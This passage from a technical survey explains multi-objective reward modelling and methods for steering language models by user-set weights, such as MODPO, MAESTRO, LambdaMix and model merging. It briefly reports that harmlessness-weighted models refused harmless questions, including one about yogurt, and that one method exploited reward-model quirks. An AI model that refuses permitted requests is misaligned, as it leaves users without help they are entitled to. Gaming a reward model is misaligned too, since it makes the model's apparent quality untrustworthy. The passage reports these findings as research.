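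A second test used five labelled examples from each category to weight the 100 components. The team repeated this with 100 random directions. Where they tried two kinds of random direction, the table gives the result for the better kind.

| Source of embeddings | Single reward | Random directions | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B reward model | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
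| Gemma 2 9B chat model | 74.6% | 63.0% | 79.6% |

Principal components perform best in every comparison. In the first row, though, random directions achieve 13.4 of the 18.6 points gained, so most of the improvement comes from having many directions and a few examples to weight them with.

These preference pairs also do not record who made each choice, so the components describe how responses differ, which may not be how people differ. Base reward functions learned from labelled users, as in *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), are at least fitted to differences between people.

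Other researchers look for components that are easier to name. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model built on such features. GPT-4o wrote descriptions of the features after seeing texts that activated them. One feature covers calculation and programming, and another covers privacy and respectful communication. In *SparseRM* (2025), four of the top ten features for a test of truthfulness concern whether a statement is correct, and another concerns jokes and pranks. Even knowing what a feature detects, a developer would still have to check whether users disagree about it.

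### Writing dimensions as rubrics

A rubric is a written set of criteria for scoring a response. GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's ratings by applying a five-level rubric to each of several qualities. A language-model judge also produced the ratings for the five code dimensions in ArmoRM, so at least 10 of ArmoRM's 19 dimensions use machine ratings. A developer who uses a language-model judge can add a dimension by writing a paragraph instead of hiring raters.

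The HelpSteer team refused to use such ratings in 2023, because nobody had established how GPT-4 was biased as a rater and people had not checked much of the data. The team later found some evidence for this concern when it compared its own reward model with a rival on the hardest conversational part of RewardBench (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference*). Its model was within 2.2 points of the rival on the subsets that people had labelled, but trailed by 10.8 to 19.2 points on those that GPT-4 had labelled. The rival's training data apparently included GPT-4 judgements. A rubric score may therefore reflect the judge's own taste as well as the quality named in the rubric.

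*Dataset Featurization* (2025) automates the choice of what goes in the rubric by finding 50 features that can be stated in plain English and fitting a linear preference model to them. In Anthropic's dataset, the feature with the largest positive weight was "includes educational content", at 0.283, and clear division into sections had 0.206. In a dataset of preferences from Reddit, conveying surprise came first, at 0.217. This method combines some advantages of both earlier approaches because the dimensions come from data and have names that a person could put on a slider. However, the weights still describe the pooled preferences of everyone in the dataset.

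### Equal weights with unequal effects

Whatever their source, weights have no fixed meaning until somebody specifies the units of the scores. Suppose a user who asks how vaccines work wants 60% depth and 40% brevity. With the scores used earlier, response A scores highest. Now suppose another developer doubles the brevity scale, so that B's score rises from 3 to 6 and C's from 1.2 to 2.4.

| Response | Depth | Brevity, old scale | Reward, old scale | Brevity, new scale | Reward, new scale |
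|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 1.2 | 6 | 2.4 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.68 |

B now wins, although the responses and the user's stated weights are the same. In the old units, the new system gives depth a weight of 0.6 and brevity 0.8, so when the slider is set to 60% depth, depth gets only 43% of the total weight.

Actual scales differ far more than this. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, reports the reward gap between better and worse responses in two such models. The gaps were 4 to 10 units in Skywork and 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM. Adding the two outputs with equal weights would in effect mean using Skywork alone.

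Converting every score to a scale from 0 to 1 only partly solves the problem, because one score may vary across the whole range while another stays near the top. In the HelpSteer2 sum, the weight on correctness is 1.8 times the weight on coherence. Correctness ratings also vary about twice as much, so correctness has roughly 3.5 times the effect on the total. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) mixes pairs of ArmoRM's outputs with equal weights in its training signal, so the two outputs in a pair may also have unequal effects.

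Dividing each score by its standard deviation is a better remedy, but it makes the weights depend on the particular set of responses. With equal weights after this adjustment, one rating point of coherence would be worth 1.3 points of helpfulness in the first HelpSteer dataset and 2.0 in the second. Coherence would count for more in the second dataset because the models that wrote its responses were more consistently coherent, even though nobody's priorities had changed.

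### Dimensions that move together

Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2. If scores follow a bell curve, two dimensions with correlation ρ rank a random pair of responses in opposite orders with probability arccos(ρ)/π, which is about 11% for helpfulness and correctness. A user who cares only about helpfulness and a user who cares only about correctness would therefore prefer the same response nearly nine times out of ten, so a slider between the two would have very little effect. The probability of opposite rankings is 48% for helpfulness and verbosity.

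Overlap also makes fitted weights hard to interpret. In the Reddit data, *Dataset Featurization* gives a weight of 0.170 to being longer and more detailed, and −0.172 to providing minimal detail. These are almost the same feature with opposite signs, so weight could shift from one to the other without changing the predictions much.

Some of the overlap may come from the raters. In a halo effect, a rater who likes a response overall scores it higher on every attribute, including ones unrelated to why they liked it. HelpSteer2's raters scored all five attributes of a response together, which could easily produce a halo effect, but the correlation of 0.94 doesn't prove that there was one. HelpSteer2 suggests that once nearly all responses are coherent, factual errors become the main thing that makes a response unhelpful. The near-zero correlation for verbosity isn't evidence against a halo effect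 either, since a high verbosity score isn't praise. One could test for the effect by planting a factual error in a clear response and seeing whether its coherence rating falls.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

ArmoRM's gate can change the weight of each dimension to suit the prompt, which fixed weights can't do. HelpSteer points out that humour may improve a story but adds nothing to a text-classification task, and may be unwelcome in a business letter. In an older dataset that rated humour, its correlation with overall quality was −0.10, but this average could easily hide prompts where jokes help.

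Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, also train a small network to predict weights from the prompt. They take the preferred response in each pair, score it with several reward models, and turn the scores r_k into target weights:

w_k = exp(r_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(r_j / τ)

where τ controls how concentrated the weights are. Their reasoning is that a preferred response is one that strikes the right balance. This is vulnerable to the problem of units. With τ = 1, scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the second reward model used a scale ten times longer, its score would be 10 and it would get 99.97% of the weight. A high score is also not the same as importance. Nearly every response in HelpSteer2 is coherent, so coherence would get a large weight even on prompts where it never decides between two responses.

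The right weights may depend on the user and the prompt together. The same person may want one line on how to convert miles to kilometres and three paragraphs about a diagnosis. A single list of weights w_u for each user can't express that, and a separate list for each kind of prompt requires each user to make more choices.

### Do named dimensions cover what people disagree about?

The best evidence that separate dimensions can explain overall helpfulness comes from the first HelpSteer dataset, where correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together account for 73% of the variation in rated helpfulness. HelpSteer describes this list as a foundation and not as exhaustive. The 73% is too high if raters' overall impression of a response influenced their scores on each dimension, which is known as a halo effect.

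In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the same annotators rated responses and chose between them, on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better". The difference in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with these choices, but when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. The five-point rating scale may be too coarse to register small differences, or the annotators may have been responding to a quality that nobody asked them about. Adding the other attributes did not improve prediction either. A reward model trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0 on RewardBench, while one trained on all five attributes scored 92.4.

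Clear sections, surprise and humour appear in the datasets that other researchers analysed, but none is a HelpSteer attribute. So a fixed list can miss things that affect people's choices, though that doesn't necessarily mean it misses the things people disagree about. A dimension could explain why some responses are better than others even if everyone agrees about it, as most people presumably do about factual errors. If half the audience likes detail and half doesn't, verbosity could explain almost none of the average rating even though people disagree about it.

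The HelpSteer datasets can't settle this because their makers removed much of the disagreement between annotators. For HelpSteer2, the NVIDIA team and their contractor discarded about half of all annotations and kept the three most similar ratings of each response, though they acknowledged that raters can differ because of personal preference. For the preference data, they dropped 10% of tasks because the annotators disagreed too much. They also excluded the 22% of pairs on which opposing choices averaged roughly zero. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88, which is useful for training a reward model for a single audience, but a researcher studying personal preferences would start with the discarded pairs.

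## How can one model be trained to serve any mix of objectives?

Once a developer has chosen the reward dimensions and fixed their units, the next step is to produce a model that follows the weights on those dimensions. Most recent work trains one preference-conditioned policy, which takes the weights as an input, rather than a separate model for each set of weights.

### One training run for each set of weights

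With the weights fixed, w · φ(x, y) is a single reward that a developer can train on with standard reinforcement learning. Researchers call this multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (MORLHF). However, each set of weights needs its own training run, and in steps of 0.1 there are 11 possible sets for two dimensions, 66 for three and 1,001 for five.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, made each run cheaper by removing the reinforcement learning. Their method, MODPO, extends direct preference optimisation (DPO) to several objectives. Suppose a developer has preference pairs that record which response is briefer, and a separate reward model for depth. The formula for the best policy can be rearranged, as in DPO, to give

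w_d · r_d + w_b · r_b = β log(π / π_ref) + β log Z(x)

where d stands for depth and b for brevity. The developer solves this for r_b and puts the result into the Bradley-Terry formula, where the term in Z(x) cancels. The loss for each pair is then

−log σ( (β / w_b) · Δ log(π / π_ref) − (w_d / w_b) · Δr_d )

where Δ means the value for the preferred response minus the value for the rejected one. The first term is the DPO loss with a rescaled β. The second is a margin that allows for depth. In the vaccine example, B beats A by 3 on brevity and loses by 3 on depth. At weights of (0.5, 0.5), the margin contributes +3, which accounts for the whole brevity gap, so training has no reason to move the policy towards either response. At (0.2, 0.8), the margin contributes only 0.75, and the policy has to shift towards B to account for the other 2.25.

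Zhou and colleagues trained models at six sets of weights on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate human choices for helpfulness and harmlessness. In one version, two reward models replaced the human choices and later scored the results. MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's, though MORLHF did slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning readily learns to refuse to answer, which is an easy way to be harmless. Training one model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with MORLHF. On a second task, answering questions from encyclopaedia text, the figures were 9.4 and 34.0.

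But each model still serves only one set of weights. Covering five dimensions in steps of 0.1 would mean training and storing 1,001 models, which at 4 GPU hours each would take about 4,000 GPU hours.

### Putting targets, directions or weights into one model

The first methods for conditioning a single model relied mainly on supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. SteerLM (2023) and Rewards-in-Context (RiC, 2024) give the model target scores. The developer adds each existing response's scores to its prompt and trains the model to produce that response. To get a long technical answer, a user would then ask for depth 3 and brevity 0. Liu and colleagues describe a second stage in RiC, in which the model writes new responses for randomly drawn preferences and the developer filters them by reward and trains the model on those that remain.

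A user can set target scores that no answer achieves together. For example, no answer about vaccines scores 3 on both dimensions, and a request for one does not show which dimension the user would give up. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, note that SteerLM and RiC both require the range of each reward in advance. RiC also requires a function that turns a user's weights into target scores. However, a user can request the compromise answer C directly by asking for 1.2 on each dimension.

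Results for RiC differ sharply between papers. In Liu and colleagues' comparison at equal weights on a dialogue dataset, RiC scored 0.34 for harmlessness and 2.00 for helpfulness, while a merger of two separately trained models scored −0.11 and 0.93. But Lee and colleagues found that RiC covered less of the trade-off than the same merging method on BeaverTails. *Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that raising the weight on an objective sometimes lowered RiC's score for it.

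Directional preference alignment (2024) gives the model a direction, which fixes the ratio between the objectives' weights, so weights of (2, 1) and (4, 2) give the same direction. For a given direction, the model writes several responses, and the developer trains it on those that score highest along that direction. The user can choose a direction without knowing which scores are attainable.

Conditional Language Policy (2024), or CLP, trains on the weighted reward itself. One version puts the weights in the prompt, and the paper found that this version is sensitive to how often each set of weights comes up in training. The second version keeps several copies of some of the model's parameters and mixes them according to the weights, so the same prompt passes through a slightly different network for each user. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the second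 version as acting on the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate words to one another.

### Adapters trained together

Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, developed the idea of changing parameters further in a method called LambdaMix. They freeze the original model and add one adapter for each objective. An adapter is a small correction to a layer's parameters, stored as the product of two thin matrices. For weights w, the layer becomes

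W(w) = W₀ + s · Σ w_k B_k A_k

where W₀ is the frozen layer, B_k A_k is the adapter for objective k and s is a constant. During training, the same weights set the mix of adapters that writes the responses and determine how much each reward counts in the update. Each adapter therefore learns from responses that it helped to produce in combination with the other.

They tested this by having Qwen3.5-9B answer risky questions at eleven sets of weights. Average helpfulness varied by 1.93 points across the settings and average harmlessness by 1.98. For the version with the weights in the prompt, the ranges were only 0.30 and 0.38. Neither range exceeded 0.18 when they varied the adapter mix but trained on equal objective weights, or when they varied the objective weights but kept the adapter mix fixed. Training every mix towards the same balance does little to make the mixes behave differently.

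LambdaMix also worked where a program could check the answers. Qwen3.6-27B solved school mathematics problems while following instructions about format, length or wording. As the weight on accuracy rose from 0 to 1, accuracy rose at every step, from 47.0% to 95.3%, while compliance with the instructions fell at every step, from 97.8% to 74.5%. Few users would probably want the settings with the lowest accuracy, but some of the errors may be formatting errors, because the test counted an answer as correct only if the model put it inside the required tags.

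On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix needed one training run with 32,000 generated responses, while training a separate model for each of five sets of weights needed 160,000. So far, Karouzos and Aletras have tested only two objectives at a time.

### Which weights should the model practise on?

A conditioned policy usually learns by maximising an average over weights:

max over policies of E_{w∼p}[ w · φ(x, y) ]

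Here p is the distribution from which training draws the weights, and the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model still applies. If p rarely produces certain weights, the policy is rarely trained on them, and poor performance there barely affects the average. Lee and colleagues prove a simple version of this. Suppose one policy is better than another by 1 point on 90% of the weights and worse by 1 point on the rest. Its average is 0.8 points higher, so training favours it, even if it does worse on the weights where the model already performed worst.

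The best choice of p also depends on the objectives. Lee and colleagues tried three Dirichlet distributions, which generate non-negative weights that sum to 1 and can favour either balanced or extreme mixes. The distribution that drew mostly balanced weights worked best of the three for harmlessness against helpfulness but worst for humour against helpfulness.

Their method, MAESTRO, changes the distribution as training proceeds:

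max over policies of min over p of E_{w∼p}[ w · φ(x, y) ]

At each step, the policy answers eight prompts with weights drawn from the distribution p, and the algorithm shifts p towards weights that gave low scores. The policy then answers 64 prompts with weights drawn from the new distribution, and reinforcement learning updates it on the weighted reward. The prompt states the weights in a sentence like "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and describes each objective.

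The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B on BeaverTails, with harmlessness and helpfulness as the objectives. Hypervolume measures how much of the trade-off a method covers (explained at the end of this section). The last column gives each method's weighted reward at the objective weights where it did worst. Panacea is an earlier method that writes the objective weights into the adapters.

| Method | How the weights enter | GPU hours | Hypervolume | Lowest weighted reward |
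|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiC | Target scores in the prompt | 20.12 | 6.60 | 0.02 |
| Panacea | Adapter parameters | 20.37 | 7.72 | 0.32 |
| Bone Soups | Merging of trained models | at least 18.78 | 9.48 | 0.41 |
| MAESTRO | Weights in the prompt | 8.95 | 10.59 | 0.76 |

Training eleven separate MORLHF models took 101.94 GPU hours, or about 9.3 each, so MAESTRO covered all the weights in roughly the GPU time needed for one fixed model. A policy trained on one pair of objectives also transferred to the other pair when the researchers changed only the text of the prompt. Its scores covered a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model's with the same prompts, which suggests that it had learned something general about following stated weights.

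The definition of "served worst" has a weakness, because a low weighted reward does not necessarily mean the policy can improve. In the vaccine example, the best achievable reward is 2.4 at weights of (0.8, 0.2) and only 1.5 at (0.5, 0.5). Even a perfect policy scores lowest at equal weights, so the algorithm would keep drawing balanced weights after the policy had nothing left to learn there. MAESTRO scores the weights by how each response ranks within its batch instead of by its raw reward, which handles differences in scale but doesn't remove this problem. A better target would be the gap between the policy's reward and the best achievable reward at those weights, but measuring that gap requires the separate models that the method is meant to avoid.

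Lee and colleagues also found a limit that no choice of weights can overcome. On a summarisation task, they paired a reward for faithfulness to the original text with each of two rewards for summary quality. In both pairs, the two reward models ranked responses almost independently. MAESTRO's front was short with one quality reward and a single point with the other, where even separately trained models barely spread out. When two dimensions are unrelated, one response can often score well on both, in which case it suits everybody.

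The evidence conflicts on whether objective weights should go in the prompt or the parameters. Putting them in the prompt worked best for Lee and colleagues but had little effect for Karouzos and Aletras. The two teams used different base models, training algorithms and prompts, and neither tested the other's method. Lee and colleagues also tried MO-ODPO, another method that puts weights in the prompt, and got almost no variation, although its developers had reported plenty with a larger model and longer training. They suspect the result depends mainly on how readily the base model already responds to such instructions. If so, comparisons on a single base model can't show which approach is better in general.

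### Weights inferred from the prompt

Most users won't want to enter a weight for each objective. Liu and colleagues' Preference Orchestrator can supply default weights by predicting them from the prompt. In one version, its predictions replace the random weights that RiC draws in its second stage. At equal weights on the dialogue dataset, this raised harmlessness from 0.34 to 0.57 and helpfulness from 2.00 to 2.10.

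In another version, the weights affect only training, and the user never sees them. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on four rewards for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and had GPT-4o judge the results.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward | 39.52% | 55.3% | 7.81 |
| Four rewards, equal weights | 41.38% | 44.2% | 7.20 |
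| Four rewards, weights from the prompt | 47.30% | 63.5% | 7.93 |

Equal weights did worse than a single reward on two of the three tests, so part of the improvement in the last row comes from using a weak baseline. The method in that row still beats the single reward on all three. But like ArmoRM's gate, it doesn't adjust for who is asking, so it doesn't help when users' preferences differ.

Liu and colleagues also offer a theorem that prompt-specific weights come closer to the best policy than fixed ones, but as printed it gives only a lower bound on the shortfall for each approach. The bound for prompt-specific weights shrinks as the training data grow, but the shortfall itself could still be large. They would need an upper bound to prove their claim.

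*Meta-Aligner*, which shares several authors with Preference Orchestrator, alternates between training the policy and training a network that proposes weights for the objectives. The network proposes weights for a prompt, the policy generates answers, and the developer keeps the 70% with the best scores. The policy learns to make those answers more likely under the proposed weights. Then, with the policy fixed, the network learns to propose weights that make the same answers more likely, while staying fairly close to weights computed from the answers' rewards. Xu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-0.6B for summarisation and Qwen3-4B for dialogue, with 2,000 test prompts. Their plotted Pareto fronts lie mostly outside those of the earlier methods.

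In one of their ablations, they took weights directly from normalised reward scores, which is how Preference Orchestrator makes its training targets, and the results were worse than with random weights. The two set-ups differ, so this doesn't refute Preference Orchestrator's results, but it supports the objection that a high score on a dimension is not evidence that the dimension is important.

*Meta-Aligner* also uses the weights in quite a restrictive way. It converts them into a vector and adds this to the model's internal state just before the model picks each word. Because the vector depends only on the weights, it raises or lowers a given word's score by the same amount at every position in the answer. This could easily make apologies or jokes more common, but it seems less suited to changes such as reordering an explanation, except through the effect of earlier words on later ones.

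### Normalising several rewards

Weights have predictable effects only if the rewards are on comparable scales, and recent training algorithms make the scales easy to adjust. In group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several responses to one prompt. The algorithm normalises each response's reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation, then makes responses with positive results more likely. With several objectives, a developer can add up the weighted rewards and normalise the total, or normalise each reward before adding. GDPO, a 2026 variant of GRPO, normalises each reward before adding, then normalises the sum across the whole batch.

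For the three vaccine responses, normalising turns the depth scores of 3, 0 and 1.2 into 1.06, −0.93 and −0.13. Doubling the depth scale would leave these numbers unchanged. But normalising can also exaggerate small differences. If three responses have coherence scores of 3.9, 4.0 and 4.0, they become −1.15, 0.58 and 0.58. A difference of a tenth of a point then has nearly as much influence as the difference between a long technical explanation and a single sentence.

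Karouzos and Aletras compared LambdaMix with and without this normalisation step. With it, hypervolume rose for all four models on helpfulness and harmlessness, where the two rewards came from learned scorers with no common scale. It rose for only two of four models on mathematics with instructions, and fell for both models on a task of rewriting comments to hide personal details. On the mathematics task, Qwen3-4B scored 0.656 with normalisation and 0.737 without. Both mathematics rewards already ranged from 0 to 1, and they suggest that normalising gave too much weight to whichever reward hardly varied within a group. Normalisation is therefore worth testing on each task, and is most promising when the raw scales differ widely.

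### What a weighted sum can't choose

Training on a weighted sum cannot make response C the favourite, because the better of A and B always scores higher. The penalty for moving away from the starting model gives C some probability, but if that model gives each response one third, C ends up with less than a third whatever the weights.

Yet C is on the Pareto front of the three responses. It drops off the front if we judge policies by their average scores, because a coin flip between A and B averages 1.5 for depth and 1.5 for brevity, which beats C on both. Lee and colleagues point out that if a developer can freely mix policies in this way, weighted sums can reach every point on the front of average scores.

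But each person reads one answer. Suppose a user values a response at the lower of its two scores, because an answer with no depth or no brevity is useless to them. The coin flip's average scores are both 1.5, so the utility of the average is 1.5. Every answer the user actually receives scores 0 on one dimension, so the average of the utilities is 0. C gives this user a utility of 1.2 every time. The two calculations always agree for a weighted sum, so the distinction is easy to miss. Multi-objective reinforcement learning calls the utility of the average the *scalarised expected return* and the average of the utilities the *expected scalarised return*.

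Chebyshev scalarisation is another way to turn several scores into one number. It takes the best attainable score z_k on each dimension and looks for the response with the smallest value of

max over k of w_k · (z_k − φ_k)

This is the largest weighted shortfall from the ideal, which here is 3 for both depth and brevity. At equal weights, A and B each fall short by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and C by 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9. C has the smallest shortfall for any weight on depth between 0.375 and 0.625. More generally, every point on a Pareto front has the smallest shortfall for some set of weights.

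The same question about averages arises here too:

| Policy | Average scores | Weighted sum at equal weights | Shortfall of the average scores | Average shortfall of the responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (3, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always B | (0, 3) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always C | (1.2, 1.2) | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Coin flip between A and B | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Applying the formula to average scores selects the coin flip, so a developer who wants C has to apply it to each response. This is also simpler, since the negative of the shortfall can serve as an ordinary reward for reinforcement learning or best-of-N.

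Chebyshev scalarisation also has drawbacks. The developer must know the best attainable scores, and the result still depends on the units of each score. A response gets credit only for improving on the dimension with the largest weighted shortfall. MODPO would need a new derivation to use Chebyshev scalarisation, because its loss depends on isolating one reward in a sum. MODPO, MAESTRO and LambdaMix all use weighted sums, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may not combine that way.

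### Hypervolume and the control that users notice

Papers usually compare fronts by hypervolume. For two objectives, the researcher plots the average scores at each set of weights and picks a reference point that is worse than all of them. Each plotted point and the reference point form opposite corners of a rectangle, and the hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together. A larger area means better scores, a wider choice of trade-offs, or both.

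With a reference point of (−1, −1), a system that offers only A and B has a hypervolume of 7. Adding C raises it to 8.44. Adding the coin flip instead raises it to 9.25, although the coin flip gives users no answer they couldn't already get. Hypervolume can therefore be higher for a system whose individual answers are all extreme. With a reference point of (0, 0), the three figures are 0, 1.44 and 2.25, so hypervolumes from papers with different reference points can't be compared.

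A high hypervolume doesn't show that the weights have much effect, either. This table gives Karouzos and Aletras's results for Qwen3.5-9B on helpfulness and harmlessness. Each range is the difference between the highest and lowest average scores across the eleven settings.

| Training | Hypervolume | Range of helpfulness | Range of harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter mix and objective weights both vary | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
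| Only the adapter mix varies | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Only the objective weights vary | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Neither varies | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Weights in the prompt | 0.776 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

The model trained only at equal weights has a higher hypervolume than the one with weights in the prompt because it gives good answers at every setting, but changing the weights has almost no effect on it. Karouzos and Aletras therefore also report the ranges and count reversals, where raising an objective's weight lowers its average score.

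Even when average scores cover a wide range with few reversals, the scores for a single prompt can reverse. In one reported example, a user asks about manipulative marketing techniques. As the weight on helpfulness rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1, the harmlessness score falls from 10.6 to 5.8, then rises to 7.8. The model refuses at the first setting, explains false scarcity at the second and describes misleading price comparisons at the third. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 1 therefore produces an answer that scores as both more helpful and more harmless.

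The scores may not match what people perceive. Lee and colleagues rescored every method's responses with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but RiC's front collapsed, which suggests that RiC had learned the quirks of particular reward models. On one dataset, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but the new one penalised them.

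None of these experiments tested whether people could tell two settings apart or thought a change matched the label on the control. In MAESTRO, for example, the scorer for humour is a classifier that favours short, casual replies over long explanations, and the prompt describes the objective as giving brief answers with quick clarifying questions or playful asides. A user who turned up the humour might mostly notice shorter answers.

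## Can trained models be combined at the time of use instead?

A preference-conditioned policy learns its objectives together, so a developer who wants to add an objective later may have to retrain the policy. A developer can instead train one policy for each objective and combine them at the time of use, according to the user's weights. Five objectives then require five training runs, rather than one for every set of weights. The same approach works for base reward functions learned from data. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out in *LoRe* that a developer needs only one policy for each function to serve any user's weights.

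### Averaging the parameters

The simplest way to combine policies is to average their parameters. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained copies of one model on different rewards and then built a new model for any weights w:

θ(w) = Σ w_k θ_k

where θ_k is the list of all the parameters in the policy trained on reward k. If a parameter is 0.10 in the depth policy and 0.30 in the brevity policy, a user with weights of (0.8, 0.2) gets 0.14. The result is an ordinary model that runs as fast as either of the originals.

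It is surprising that this works, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a and then by b. The settings (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both multiply the input by 6, but their average, (0, 0), turns every input into 0. Two large models trained from scratch can differ in this way throughout. Models fine-tuned from the same model usually stay close to it, and over short distances the output is nearly linear in the parameters. Rame and colleagues show that the error in this approximation shrinks with the square of the distance between the models. When the models are close, the merged model's predictions are therefore roughly the average of the originals' predictions.

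They trained LLaMA-7B on pairs of rewards for several tasks, including summarising news articles and Reddit posts. For summaries, one reward measured completeness and the other factual accuracy. Merging produced a front close to that of models trained separately for each set of reward weights. On news, the area between the front and an ideal point, where smaller is better, was 0.367 for merging and 0.340 for separate training. On Reddit, it was 1.176 for merging and 1.186 for separate training. But training used outputs of only 16 to 32 tokens (words or parts of words). In the tasks other than summarising, both rewards measured whether an answer was adequate, so they probably conflicted little.

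In *Personalized Soups* (2023), Jang, Kim and colleagues applied the same idea to users' preferences about style. They defined three pairs of opposite preferences, covering how much expertise an answer assumes, how much detail it gives and how friendly it sounds, and trained a policy for each of the six preferences. A user picks one preference from each pair, and the system averages the three matching policies, so it never has to merge two opposites. Six training runs therefore cover eight types of user, and with ten pairs, 20 runs would cover 1,024.

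### When merging fails

Merging does worst when the rewards conflict. In an image-captioning experiment, Rame and colleagues found that separate training did better than merging when one of the two rewards was METEOR, a metric that improved at the expense of the others. They suggest that opposed rewards move the parameters further apart, so the linear approximation no longer holds.

Another problem is that merging uses the same weights for every parameter, although the best compromise may differ from one parameter to the next. Rame and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which each reward falls quadratically as the parameters move away from their best values. Let M be the largest ratio, for any parameter, between how sharply the two rewards fall. If each policy beats the other by the same amount on its own reward, then at equal weights merging loses at most

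¼ · ((M − 1) / (M + 1))²

of that amount. This is 2.8% for M = 2 and 16.7% for M = 10.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, prove that merging may not produce the best policy for a weighted reward, whatever merging weights the developer tries. Their proof constructs a case where this happens, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. They also describe a version of the (2, 3) problem in real language models. Attention layers multiply two matrices, and reversing the signs of both doesn't change the layer's output but can ruin a merger.

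### Mixing the predictions

Shi and colleagues instead keep the policies separate and combine their probabilities, a method they call multi-objective decoding. Suppose each policy is the exact optimum for its own reward, and all the policies have the same starting model and the same penalty β. Then π_k(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r_k(x, y) / β), as for any single reward. Now raise each policy's probability to the power w_k and multiply the results. Because the weights sum to 1, the powers of π_ref combine into a single π_ref, and the rewards add up in the exponent:

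Π π_k(y | x)^(w_k) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(Σ w_k r_k(x, y) / β) / (a number that doesn't depend on y)

Apart from that number, the right side is the formula for the best policy under the weighted reward. So if we take the weighted geometric mean of the policies and rescale it to sum to 1, we get the policy we would aim for in a new training run. The calculation doesn't use a reward model.

For example, take two responses with equal starting probabilities and set β = 1.

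| Policy | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Best for rewards (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Best for rewards (0, 1) | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Geometric mean at equal weights, rescaled | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Plain average | 0.57 | 0.43 |

The weighted rewards are 1 and 0.5, which differ by 0.5, and σ(0.5) = 0.62, so the geometric mean is exactly right and the plain average is not. Equal weights still favour the first response, because the responses differ by 2 on the first reward and by only 1 on the second. The units of the rewards therefore matter. The penalty matters too, because halving β for one policy would have the same effect as doubling its reward.

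This method also depends on a penalty. Without one, the depth policy in the vaccine example would always write A and the brevity policy would always write B. Suppose the model could also write a fourth response that scored 2 on both dimensions. It would be the best choice at equal weights, but neither policy would ever write it, so we couldn't tell from their behaviour that it was good. With a penalty, each policy keeps some probability on its second choices.

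If the weights don't sum to 1, the formula needs an extra factor of the starting model raised to the power 1 − Σ w_k. With a single policy and a weight of λ, this becomes the method that *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses to adjust how strongly training affects a model. It is equivalent to retraining with a penalty of β/λ. In the vaccine example, λ = 3.33 turns the policy that writes A 68% of the time into the one that writes it 98% of the time. The realigned models behaved much like retrained ones, although at λ = 10 a chat model began to lose coherence. The same method could let users control how much the model adapts to them.

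### One token at a time

The derivation applies to whole responses, but a language model writes one token at a time, and rescaling over every possible response would take far too long. Shi and colleagues therefore take the geometric mean of the policies' probabilities for each possible next token and pick the token with the highest result. This is an approximation, because it doesn't account for how much the policies will disagree later in the response.

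The vaccine example shows how mixing policies word by word can go wrong. With β = 1, a policy trained only on depth writes A 82% of the time, B 4% and C 14%. For a policy trained only on brevity, the figures for A and B are reversed. At equal weights, the exact mixture gives A and B 36.5% each and C 27%. If A and B start with the same word and C starts with a different one, both policies give the shared word a probability of 86%, one because it leads to A and the other because it leads to B. If we mix their predictions and sample word by word, we also get that word 86% of the time. The policies disagree only after that word, when it is too late to switch to C, so C gets 14% instead of 27%.

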